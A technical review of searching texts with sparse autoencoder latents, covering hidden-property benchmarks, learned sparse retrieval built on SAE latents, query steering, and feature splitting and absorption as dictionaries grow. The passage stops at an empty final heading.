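Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026), in *OBLIQ-Bench*, built a harder benchmark for properties that texts don't state. It has five tasks:

| Task | What the search has to find | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | An implied stance on an armed conflict | 72,122 |
| Chat failures | Conversations in which a chatbot makes a particular kind of error | 507,729 |
| Maths | Problems that need the same solution technique | 3,508 |
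| Writing style | Other passages by the same author | 10,389 |
| Hearings | One passage from the US Congress, given a vague recollection | 213,650 |

To find the relevant tweets, conversations and maths problems, language models first described the hidden property of individual texts, such as the error in a conversation. They then grouped similar descriptions and wrote a query for each group, avoiding distinctive words from the texts. For the other two tasks, the author or the source passage determined the correct answers.

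The main measure is NDCG@10, which uses only the first ten results. A relevant text at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to the total, which is then divided by the highest total possible. If the only two relevant texts are at ranks 1 and 3, NDCG@10 is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63) = 0.92.

Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which is newer than the Gemini model in the study by Jiang and colleagues, was the best dense embedding overall, but its scores were still very low. A search agent in which the language model GPT-5.2 ran four rounds of searches with this embedding did better on most tasks. It did much worse on writing style, probably because turning a passage into a search query keeps its subject but loses its style.

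To check that the tasks were possible, Tchuindjo and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a pool of several hundred texts that included all the relevant ones and asked it to rank them. It did far better than any of the search methods. The model could often recognise the relevant texts once it had them, so the main obstacle was finding them.

In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) then trained a dense embedding model with three billion parameters for searches of this kind. A language model described the hidden property of each training text and wrote a query for that property without using names or rare words from the text. For writing style, they also used an older author-recognition model to pair passages it rated as similar in style, and trained the new model to place each pair close together.

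These are the NDCG@10 scores on the benchmark's original relevance labels:

| Task | Gemini Embedding 2 | GPT-5.2 search agent | OBLIQ-IR | GPT-5.2 with the relevant texts in its pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.068 | 0.141 | 0.177 | 0.331 |
| Chat failures | 0.057 | 0.070 | no improvement | 0.397 |
| Maths | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.171 | 0.279 |
| Writing style | 0.164 | 0.061 | 0.211 | 0.515 |
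| Hearings | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0.281 | 0.913 |

The OBLIQ-IR scores on tweets, maths and hearings are measured after a language model reorders the first 100 results. Without this step, the score is 0.151 on tweets and 0.140 on maths, where the embedding alone is no better than Gemini Embedding 2. The gain on writing style comes entirely from training. Leaving out the training pairs from the author-recognition model more than halved the writing-style score, to 0.096.

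Dense embeddings can therefore learn to find at least some hidden properties. But Abdalla and colleagues designed the training around the types of query in the benchmark, and they don't claim it works for other types. The SAE method needs no training for a new property if the dictionary already has suitable latents.

Neither study tested an SAE embedding. Tchuindjo and colleagues call for search systems that make the hidden attributes of documents available at search time, and SAE embeddings are one way to do this. It is unclear whether they would score well, because these properties are much rarer and more specific than those in the earlier benchmark. In the chat task, an average query has about 22 relevant conversations among more than half a million, or one in 23,000. A latent that is wrongly active on only 1% of conversations would produce about 5,000 false matches.

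Some of the tasks also suit the method badly. One tweet query is for posts that mock people who treat distant fighting as entertainment. A weighted sum might rank a tweet that is strongly about war above one that combines all the elements. The texts in the maths task are problems without solutions, and the technique may become apparent only after solving them. GPT-5.2 ranked them much better when it also had the solutions (0.434 against 0.279). The query for writing style is a passage rather than a description, so there is nothing to match with the labels.

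The chat failures would be the most informative test. Goodfire trained the SAE on chatbot conversations, and some failures, such as getting stuck in a loop, already have their own latents. Detecting others requires comparing distant parts of a conversation, as when a chatbot breaks a formatting rule that the user gave several turns earlier. One latent could be active on the rule and another on the text that breaks it, without either showing that the two conflict.

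## Can sparse autoencoder latents work in ordinary search by subject?

Most people search by subject, such as the side effects of a drug, rather than by tone. SAE latents can support subject searches too, because a search engine can index them as it indexes words. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do this. The best perform as well as systems that train a language model to weight words, but score below the strongest dense models.

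### Latents as index terms

A search engine that matches words keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Here is a small invented index with latents in place of words. The number after each document is the latent's activation:

| Latent | Documents |
|---|---|
| volcanoes | A (4), C (1) |
| hotels | B (3), C (2) |
| recipes | D (5) |

For a query that activates "volcanoes" and "hotels", a search engine with an inverted index reads only the two short lists of documents that activate those latents. This saves a lot of work when a document has a hundred active latents out of 65,536. Dense embeddings don't benefit from an inverted index, because nearly every document has a non-zero value in every dimension. SAE activations are also never negative, so formulas designed for word counts can work with them.

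One of these is BM25, which has already come up as a way to correct sums for repetition and length. It also gives more weight to rare words. This weight is the inverse document frequency (IDF), and a simple version is

IDF = log(N / (1 + n))

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word that occurs in half of them has an IDF of 0.7, and a word that occurs in one in 10,000 has an IDF of 9.2.

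BM25 only finds exact matches. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, give the example of a query about the "womb" whose best answer says "uterus". In another example, someone asks when "the fall" starts, and BM25 returns a passage about the speed of falling objects.

Learned sparse retrieval tackles this problem by training a language model to choose the index terms and their weights. In SPLADE, the best-known method, the model reads a text and gives every entry j in its vocabulary a score v at each token i. The weight of that entry for the whole text is

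wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + max(0, vᵢⱼ))

SPLADE can give a passage about the uterus a weight for "womb" even if the word never appears in it. To compare a query with a document, the search engine multiplies their weights for each vocabulary entry and adds up the products. SPLADE learns from queries with known good and bad answers, and a penalty during training keeps most weights at zero.

SPLADE's index terms come from the language model's vocabulary of words and word pieces, so "Indian", "Indians" and "indian" are separate terms. An SAE could replace them with terms that represent meanings, so synonyms and translations might share a term.

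### Using the SAE as it is

Two systems train an SAE only to reconstruct its input and then search with its latents. One is Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval (CL-SR), by Park and colleagues. They left SimLM, a dense retrieval model, unchanged and trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on its embeddings of MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine questions and 8.8 million web passages. For every latent that a query and a passage share, CL-SR multiplies the two activations and the latent's inverse document frequency (IDF), after limiting large activations and correcting for length as BM25 does.

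The measure in this table, MRR@10, is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or 0 if none of the first ten is correct, averaged over all queries:

| Method | MRR@10 | Index size |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 0.183 | 0.67 GB |
| SPLADE | 0.340 | 2.6 GB |
| CL-SR, up to 24 latents per passage | 0.343 | 0.57 GB |
| CL-SR, up to 65 latents per passage | 0.368 | 1.27 GB |
| SimLM | 0.411 | 26.0 GB |

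The larger version of CL-SR keeps about 90% of SimLM's score with 5% of the storage. On an ordinary processor, it took 154 milliseconds per query, compared with 924 for SimLM, although SimLM took 6 on a graphics card. CL-SR also helps when a query and a passage use different words for the same thing. On the 988 queries for which BM25 didn't find the right passage in its first 1,000 results, CL-SR scored 0.143, compared with 0.106 for SPLADE and 0.185 for SimLM.

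These conditions favoured CL-SR. The SAE was trained on the same passages it later indexed, and Park and colleagues tuned the scoring formula on the queries in the table. They also used an older SPLADE model for comparison, because newer ones benefit from more elaborate training. On two other sets of questions about the same passages, the larger version of CL-SR matched SPLADE in one (an NDCG@10 of 0.686 against 0.683) and did worse in the other (0.634 against 0.671).

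*Latent Terms*, the system of Clavié and colleagues, is a better test of search on unfamiliar texts. They trained their SAEs on general educational web pages and then tested them on BEIR, a set of 15 search collections that range from finance to Covid research. The table shows the average NDCG@10 for three existing retrieval models, first with their usual way of comparing texts and then with BM25 on their latents:

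| Retrieval model | Usual method | BM25 on latents |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419 and SPLADE-v3 scored 0.502, so latents not trained for search can compete with a vocabulary trained for it. The small gain for Nomic depends on tuning BM25 separately for each collection. On the 14 collections with results for the default settings, the latents averaged 0.527 and Nomic's usual method averaged 0.530.

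Contriever and Nomic normally compress a text into one vector, while the SAE works on their token activations before that step. GTE-ModernColBERT, the only model that did worse with latents, already compares texts token by token. The gains may therefore come largely from using information about individual tokens, and less from the SAE itself.

Results on LIMIT support this explanation. Its simple queries are easy for word matching but hard for single vectors. In its first 20 results, Contriever found 2.7% of the relevant documents with its usual method and 51.0% with latents. BM25 on words found 94.9%. GTE-ModernColBERT again did slightly worse with latents, at 83.2% instead of 85.7%.

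The SAE was not trained for search, but the models underneath it were. When Clavié and colleagues applied the same method to BERT, an older language model without such training, the average score on BEIR was only 0.245, far below BM25 on words. Jiang and colleagues also used an SAE on a language model not trained for search, Llama 3.3 70B. That model is much larger and newer than BERT, so its latents might do better, but the BERT result is a reason not to assume that they would match a dense retriever on subject searches.

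Both systems search much better when they weight latents by rarity. Clavié and colleagues found that a few latents are active in a very large share of texts while most are rare, much like words. If a search just multiplies activations and adds them up, the common latents can outweigh the informative ones. On five BEIR collections, this simpler method reduced the score for Nomic's latents from 0.582 to 0.381. For CL-SR, it reduced MRR@10 from 0.368 to 0.316. SPLADE, by contrast, scored higher with simple multiplication (0.568) than with BM25 (0.455), probably because its training penalty already discourages very common entries.

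### Training a language model to search with latents

The alternative is to start with an SAE and then train the language model on queries and relevant documents. Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) did this with SPLARE, a system they describe in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They applied a ready-made SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 26 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the SAE fixed and trained the language model to activate the same latents for a query and its relevant documents. By default, SPLARE keeps at most 40 latents for a query and 400 for a document.

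For a fair comparison, they also trained a SPLADE version of the same language model on the same data. These are the scores of the multilingual versions, out of 100:

| Tests | SPLADE | SPLARE |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9 | 59.3 |
| Many languages | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| MIRACL (18 languages, or fewer in some versions) | 69.9 | 71.7 |
| XTREME-UP (queries in less common languages, documents in English) | 56.2 | 58.6 |
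| Computer code | 64.3 | 63.0 |

The differences are small in English and clearer across languages, presumably because many latents respond to a concept in any language. One example is a Tamil query about how many Indians died under British rule. SPLARE's strongest latents for it include ones for India, colonial powers and military casualties. SPLARE ranked the correct English document 4th, while SPLADE ranked it 23rd. On code, Formal and colleagues found that the most active latents were often too generic, and they suggest training an SAE on code instead.

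SPLARE is also competitive with some dense embeddings. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, scored 58.0 on the English tests and 59.3 on the multilingual ones. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored well above both, at 69.4 and 70.9.

The training may make the latents' labels less reliable. The SAE is fixed, but the language model that feeds it has changed, and the labels describe the original model. In the Tamil example, the third-strongest latent has a label about traditional experiences and "unique local accommodation", which has little to do with deaths under British rule. That label might always have been poor, or the training might have changed what the latent represents.

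Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Concepts*, tried a similar approach with DistilBERT, a much smaller model. Their system, SAE-SPLADE, starts with an SAE of 65,536 latents trained on MS MARCO passages. They then train the language model and the SAE's encoder together for search. With at most eight latents per token, SAE-SPLADE scored 37.6 on MS MARCO (MRR@10 times 100), almost the same as a SPLADE model trained on the same data, which scored 37.7. On 13 BEIR collections, SAE-SPLADE scored 49.2 and the SPLADE model scored 48.8.

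SAE-SPLADE also needs less computation. An average query and document have 0.67 active entries in common, compared with 1.47 for SPLADE, so a search has to process fewer index entries. But most of this saving comes from the limit of eight entries per token. Zong and colleagues applied the same limit to a word vocabulary and to one that started from random directions:

| Starting vocabulary | MS MARCO | LoTTE (search in other domains) | Entries in common |
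|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 37.5 | 69.4 | 0.67 |
| SAE latents | 37.6 | 68.8 | 0.66 |
| Random directions | 36.8 | 68.2 | 1.16 |

With the same limit, words do about as well as latents and need no more computation. Even random directions are nearly as accurate, so search training accounts for much of the accuracy. An SAE is a better starting point for that training than random directions, but for English these results give little reason to prefer latents to words.

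The case for sparse autoencoder latents is again somewhat stronger across languages. In a version for seven languages, a document's translations shared an average of 11.5 active latents, compared with 8.6 entries for SPLADE. Each document had about 163 active latents, so most still differed between languages.

The two studies differ on whether a wider SAE improves search. Formal and colleagues found that search improved steadily as they widened the SAE from about 16,000 latents to a million. Zong and colleagues saw little benefit from doubling the width between 32,768 and 131,072 latents. Zong's group used a much smaller language model and changed the SAE during training, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

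### What a dense embedding loses

An SAE applied to a finished dense embedding replaces its hundreds or thousands of numbers with k active latents. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, measured how much this reduces the quality of medical search. They trained SAEs on embeddings of CURE, a collection of 244,600 medical texts, and tested them on CURE and five other collections. Two of the five, NFCorpus and MIRIAD, also come from academic literature. The other three pair questions from online forums with web pages and Wikipedia articles.

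This table shows the original NDCG@10 (out of 100) for two embedding models, and the change when a search uses only the active latents. These SAEs learned only to reconstruct embeddings:

| Collection | Gemini | k = 64 | k = 256 | BGE | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 52.8 | −7.0 | −3.1 | 53.1 | −5.2 | +0.1 |
| NFCorpus | 42.2 | −9.4 | −4.3 | 38.2 | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| MIRIAD | 84.9 | −8.7 | −3.8 | 77.2 | −7.9 | −1.4 |
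| Bioinformatics | 51.4 | −9.5 | −6.0 | 27.0 | −2.9 | +1.6 |
| Biology | 32.9 | −13.2 | −6.1 | 12.7 | −4.9 | −2.5 |
| Medical sciences | 52.5 | −9.5 | −5.4 | 27.8 | −4.7 | +0.1 |

With 256 latents, BGE loses 0.6 points on average and Gemini loses 4.8. Gemini's embeddings have three times as many dimensions and score much higher on the forum questions before the SAE is applied, so they probably contain more useful detail for the SAE to miss. A small loss with one embedding model doesn't guarantee a small loss with a better one.

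Bouchacourt and Brison compared the codes by cosine similarity, without weighting latents by rarity. Such weighting might recover some of the loss. With k = 32, Park and colleagues obtained an MRR@10 of 0.343 from weighted latents, compared with 0.328 from dense embeddings decoded from the latents.

Bouchacourt and Brison also trained SAEs to make each query's code similar to the codes of its relevant documents. On CURE, this raised Gemini's score with 256 latents to 59.9, compared with 52.8 for the original embeddings. But a network with the same training and no sparsity limit reached 62.1, so the improvement came from the training, not the latents. The trained Gemini codes did worse than the original embeddings on all five unseen collections. On the medical sciences collection, for example, they scored 47.9, compared with 52.5 for the original embeddings.

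They argue that sparsity limits the damage from specialising in one collection, because a network with fewer active latents has less room to memorise that collection's details. The medical sciences result supports this, since the network without a sparsity limit fell much further, to 38.7. On MIRIAD, however, the network without the limit scored higher, at 84.4 against 80.5 for the sparse one. Sparsity seems to help most on texts unlike the training collection, and even there the original Gemini embedding is still more accurate.

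An earlier experiment found a similar drop in retrieval quality outside medicine. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, trained an SAE on BGE embeddings of MS MARCO, with an added training goal of preserving the original similarities between queries and documents. With 128 active latents, MRR fell from 0.361 to 0.331 on MS MARCO and from 0.370 to 0.298 on collections from BEIR. Without that goal, it fell to 0.276 on MS MARCO.

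The latents let a user see why a document ranked where it did. Bouchacourt and Brison describe a query about laboratory monitoring for newborns who take retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The passage ranked 4th is about acne patients and never mentions children, but it strongly activates latents for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance. A passage that answers the query ranked 23rd. It lists the necessary blood tests without the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", so only the latent for infant health raises its score.

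Labels seem to describe subjects well enough for explanations like this. In a test by Park and colleagues, graduate students who were given the labels and strengths of a passage's active latents picked the right passage out of ten 94.3% of the time. In a smaller test by Bouchacourt and Brison, five medical experts judged whether a latent was active on each of 30 passages, and their combined judgments were correct for 27. Those latents came from the 60 with the best scores in an automatic test, so the result doesn't show how good a typical label is.

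### Steering a dense search

A user who sees that the wrong latent is influencing a search can try to change that latent's value, which is called steering. Steering works with an existing collection of dense embeddings. The SAE encodes the query's embedding, and the user raises a latent or sets it to zero. The decoder then turns the edited code back into a dense embedding, which the search engine uses as the new query.

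The decoder adds up directions, so raising latent i by an amount δ changes the decoded query x̂ to

x̂′ = x̂ + δdᵢ

where dᵢ is the latent's direction. The dot product with a document y therefore changes by δ(dᵢ · y), and documents that point in the latent's direction move up the ranking. Setting a latent to zero is the same operation with δ equal to minus its activation.

Suppose a query about university education has a dot product of 0.80 with a document about campus life and 0.78 with one about graduate jobs. The direction of an "employment" latent has a dot product of 0.1 with the first document and 0.5 with the second. Raising the latent by 0.1 in the query gives scores of 0.81 and 0.83, so the document about jobs now ranks higher.

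Decoding can make retrieval worse even if the user changes nothing, because the decoder doesn't reproduce the original embedding exactly. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, decoding with 128 active latents reduced MRR from 0.361 to 0.346 on MS MARCO. Adding δdᵢ directly to the original embedding should avoid this loss while changing each dot product by the same amount as editing the latent and decoding would.

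Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders*, applied steering to a search system for more than 420,000 abstracts in astronomy and computer science. They report that changes made through SAE latents can be interpreted with about 10% higher accuracy when the changed queries stay equally close to the original. This is evidence that the changes are recognisable, but it doesn't show that people find better papers.

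Kang and colleagues tested how changing latents affects search scores. For each query, they found its most active latent and raised that latent in the documents already known to be relevant. With the strongest change, MRR reached a perfect 1.0. They also took the latents that the relevant documents activated most and raised them in the queries. Scores rose at first, then fell as the change grew stronger.

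These scores are weak evidence of how well steering would work in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide what to change. As Bouchacourt and Brison point out, the test shows that the latent space contains information about relevance, but not that a user could find the right latent. Kang and colleagues give a more realistic example with the question "What is the primary focus of a university education?" Raising a latent for employment increased the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three, and raising one for learning and growth increased the number on that theme from three to five.

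Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried removing a subject from a query instead. They trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences and set one latent to zero in each of four example queries. One query was about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery. When they set a latent for industrial safety to zero, the original top result dropped to ninth place, and sentences about changes to regulations moved up.

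Removing a latent doesn't always remove its subject, though. For a query about a record for the longest jump at the Olympic trials, Shin and Kim set a latent for jumping to zero. Most of the new results were about other records, but a sentence about the long jumper Mike Powell moved up from fourth to third. Other latents, or the remaining mention of records, could have kept it high in the results.

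Shin and Kim give no search scores, and they don't show results for a query that the SAE decodes without any change. Some of the movement in their rankings could therefore come from imperfect reconstruction. Running that search would separate the effect of reconstruction from the effect of the change.

Latents that mix meanings are another obstacle. Kang and colleagues list one with the description "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", which was among the most active on a passage about divorce lawyers' fees. Someone who raised its value to find more legal documents might also get documents about tennis. Shin and Kim found a latent for "Ajax" that responds to the football club, a warship and the Greek hero.

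### From subject to tone

In all of these search benchmarks, the correct answers are documents on the right subject, whatever their tone or style. Good scores therefore show that latents can store subject information compactly and match it across different words. They don't show that the same latents can find hedged or sarcastic texts, which Jiang and colleagues try to do with their property searches.

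IDF weighting, which helps with search by subject, might even make tone harder to find. Park and colleagues describe a passage about prices and wages in the 1960s. Before weighting, one of its strongest latents is "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", with a value of 4.94. IDF reduces this to zero because the latent is so common, while a latent for financial and social conditions around 1960 rises from 0.90 to 5.80. This clearly helps someone searching for material on the 1960s. But a latent for formal or explanatory writing may also be active in a large share of documents, and IDF would then give it little weight. A rare property, such as the use of emojis in long prompts, would lose less weight.

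Search training could have a similar effect. A question and its answer usually share a subject but may differ in tone, as when an anxious question gets a calm answer. Training that makes their codes more alike could therefore weaken the latents for tone. This is a hypothesis, because neither Formal and colleagues nor Zong and colleagues measured whether their models keep those latents.

Subject search also uses the query differently, encoding it as if it were a document. That wouldn't work for a property such as hedging, because the request "answers that hedge" isn't itself hedged. A user would still have to select latents by their labels, as in property-based retrieval. An inverted index could then retrieve documents with those latents, just as it does for subjects.

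Steering could in principle combine the two kinds of search. A user could start with an ordinary query about a drug's side effects and raise a latent for cautious language, which should favour cautious documents on that subject. Shin and Kim found some latents that aren't about subjects, such as one for introducing quotations, but all four of their steering examples remove a subject. A useful test would be to raise a latent for tone and have people judge whether the new results have more of that tone and are still about the original subject.

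## What happens to features as the dictionary grows?

Someone who wants to find apologies needs a latent that is active on apologies in general. Whether an SAE has one depends partly on its dictionary width. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, such as one for apologies about late replies, and these can replace the general latent on some or all apologies. Many researchers have therefore thought that choosing a width means choosing between broad and specific features. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues argued that a wide enough dictionary has both, as long as enough latents can be active at once.

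### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first described feature splitting in 2023. They found groups of latents with similar directions and related meanings, and these groups had more members in larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found the same pattern in 2024 in SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. In a dictionary of 34 million latents, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio. A smaller dictionary had a broader latent for San Francisco. The larger dictionaries also had latents for concepts that the smaller ones lacked altogether.

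Extra latents can cover new concepts or divide up old ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment that doubled a dictionary's width. Only a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as before, using fewer active latents per input.

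O'Neill and colleagues also found splitting in their SAEs for embeddings of scientific abstracts. For each latent in a larger SAE, they looked for the latent in a smaller one with the most similar direction. Some latents recurred with almost the same direction, activations and meaning. Others were active on some of the same abstracts as their closest match but had a distinct meaning, as expected from splitting. A few had almost nothing in common with their closest match, so the smaller SAE had probably missed those concepts. Matches became less similar when the researchers increased the width or allowed more active latents.

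Broad and specific latents also occurred together within a single SAE. O'Neill and colleagues describe feature families, each with a broad parent latent and several narrower children that are often active with the parent but rarely with each other. In the astrophysics SAEs, the share of latents in a well-labelled family fell from 36% in the narrowest to 24% in the widest. In the computer science SAEs, it rose from 23% to 41%. The wider SAEs also allowed more active latents, so these figures don't isolate the effect of width, but they don't suggest that broad latents steadily disappear.

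Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A user who wants both kinds of token can select both latents. A general latent that looks intact but is inactive on some of its cases is harder to deal with.

### Feature absorption

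Chanin and colleagues studied this problem using the first letters of words, because the correct answers are known. One of their SAEs, for the language model Gemma 2 2B, has about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on an average token. Latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on every S word and nothing else. But it is inactive on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds only to variants of "short", is active instead.

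Latent 1085 also encodes the first letter. Its direction is only slightly similar to the one a linear probe uses to detect an initial S, with a cosine of 0.12. That is about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Setting it to zero reduced the language model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one's function.

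A simple calculation shows why training for sparsity can favour it. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is then s + w. Here are two dictionaries that can both rebuild it:

| Dictionary | Active on "short" | Total activation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and w | Both latents, at 1 each | 2 | 0 |
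| s and (s + w)/√2 | Second latent only, at √2 | 1.41 | 0 |

On "short", the second dictionary uses one latent instead of two and has a lower total activation. It therefore does better under a penalty on activation, and also under a limit on the number of active latents, because the freed slot can go to something else. The general latent is still active on "sand", so it becomes a latent for words that start with S, except "short".

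Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. When one feature occurred only with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a case like this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the proof compares only a narrow family of solutions, so it doesn't establish that the best possible SAE would absorb features.

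In real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate, which is

(words whose first letter a specific latent has absorbed) / (words whose first letter the probe gets right)

Every SAE tested showed absorption, with higher rates in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives average rates of up to about 0.35 for a broad set of dictionaries. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several specific latents together replace the general one or where the general latent is only weakly active.

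All of this evidence comes from spelling, and later studies such as *Tree SAE* (2026) use the same first-letter test, so it doesn't show how often absorption affects tone. If it does, it would affect short texts most. A long letter with several apologies would probably activate a general apology latent at least once, but a one-line message might contain only the kind of apology that a specific latent has absorbed. The message's embedding would then have a zero for apologies in general.

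### Training nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues argue that a small dictionary misses many concepts, while a large one covers more of them but, because of absorption, has general latents that fail to activate on some inputs they should cover. They show this in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" because a new latent for that name activated instead.

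Their remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest consists of the first few thousand latents, the next adds more, and the largest contains them all. Each has to rebuild the activation vector without help from the latents outside it. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, training reduces the sum

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

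over all the chosen sizes m.

Suppose the inner dictionary has the general latent for S words but no latent for "short". Its error on "short" is ‖w‖² = 1 if the general latent is active and ‖s + w‖² = 2 if it is inactive. The full dictionary can rebuild the vector perfectly either way, so the summed error is lower when the general latent stays active, which discourages absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest of which was 2,048. This table compares it with a standard SAE of the same width. Both had an average of 40 active latents per token:

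| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption with little loss of accuracy, although training took about 50% longer. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

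One of their tests resembles how SAE embeddings describe documents. It has 35 classification tasks, including sentiment, language and profession. For each task, the researchers averaged every latent over a text's tokens, picked the most relevant latent and trained a simple classifier on it. Matryoshka SAEs beat the standard design at every sparsity level, so their advantage isn't limited to spelling.

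Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on models trained to play board games, however, and did slightly worse when many latents were active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run or at every sparsity level. The inner dictionaries also tend to learn the features that reduce reconstruction error most, so a general property that is rare in the training data, such as sarcasm in a collection of web pages, may not be among the first 2,048 latents.

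### The argument that broad features return

Peng and colleagues think that standard SAEs can keep broad features without nested training. Their theory starts from the assumption that a model builds its representation f(x) of a text x by adding up directions:

f(x) = A z(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

The columns of A are the directions a₁ to a_M, one for each feature the model can represent. The numbers z₁(x) to z_M(x) measure how strongly each feature is present in the text x. They are never negative, and at most K are above zero for any text. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the active features might include tennis, each player, a championship match, England and a decisive victory. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic.

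Peng and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds and texts combine the features in enough different ways, representing every text exactly with a dictionary smaller than the atomic one requires at least 2K features for some texts. In their example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree alone, which takes "sidewalktree" and a second word meaning "no sidewalk".

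Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full atomic dictionary and rebuild their inputs only approximately. The recovery principle says which features such an SAE will still find. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every feature after the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Widening the dictionary makes T(m) smaller, so more features meet the condition, starting with the most common. A feature that meets it at one width also meets it at every larger width. Broad features are usually more common than the specific ones they contain, so they should be among the first to qualify.

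The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose the shares fall with the square of the rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first. T(m) is then about p₁/m, and feature i meets the condition if i² is at most m/C. Even with a generous C = 1, the guarantee covers only the 100 most common features with 10,000 latents, and the 200 most common with 40,000. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover a much larger share in simulations, so the formula probably understates how many features SAEs recover.

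The principle also requires that the SAE allow K active latents, that its error be close to the lowest possible, and that no feature occur only together with another. Hierarchies break the last condition, since every text about dogs is also about pets. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for families with one parent and two children. In this version, a large enough SAE has one latent that is active on the parent's texts and one for each child.

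### One, two or three latents for pets

To explain why a broad feature might disappear and then return, Peng and colleagues imagine a model with directions for pets, cats and dogs. A text about cats has the representation pet + cat, and a text about dogs has pet + dog. What the SAE learns depends on how many latents are available for the family:

| Latents available | Directions learned | Active on a cat text | Active on a dog text | Squared error |
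|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Mostly pet, with some cat and dog | The only latent | The only latent | 0.5 |
| Two | pet + cat; pet + dog | pet + cat | pet + dog | 0 |
| Three | pet; cat; dog | pet and cat | pet and dog | 0 |

With two latents, neither is active on both kinds of text, so the general feature seems to have disappeared. It returns when a third latent is added. If this is right, feature splitting is a temporary stage that occurs at intermediate dictionary sizes.

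In this example, however, two latents already reconstruct both texts perfectly, with only one active per text. Learning the three separate directions would not improve reconstruction, and it would increase the loss under a sparsity penalty.

Separate directions become useful when feature strengths vary. Suppose a text is mostly about pets and mentions cats only briefly, so its representation is pet + 0.3 cat. The combined latent always adds pets and cats in equal amounts, so its closest approximation is 0.65 of each, with a squared error of 0.245. Separate latents for pets and cats reconstruct the representation exactly, but both have to be active.

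The theory also differs from the account of absorption in what it assumes about feature strength. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, every active feature has a strength of 1, so one combined latent can always replace a parent and child. Peng and colleagues let strengths vary and allow a child to be stronger than its parent. Fixed strengths may be realistic for spelling, since a word either starts with S or doesn't, and varying strengths may be realistic for tone, since a text can be more or less sarcastic. Tone might therefore be less prone to absorption than spelling, but nobody has tested this.

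Theorists disagree about whether hierarchies can survive. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". On this view, a model may have broad features even if the dictionary splits them, but a larger dictionary wouldn't recover them.

### Tests on two embedding models

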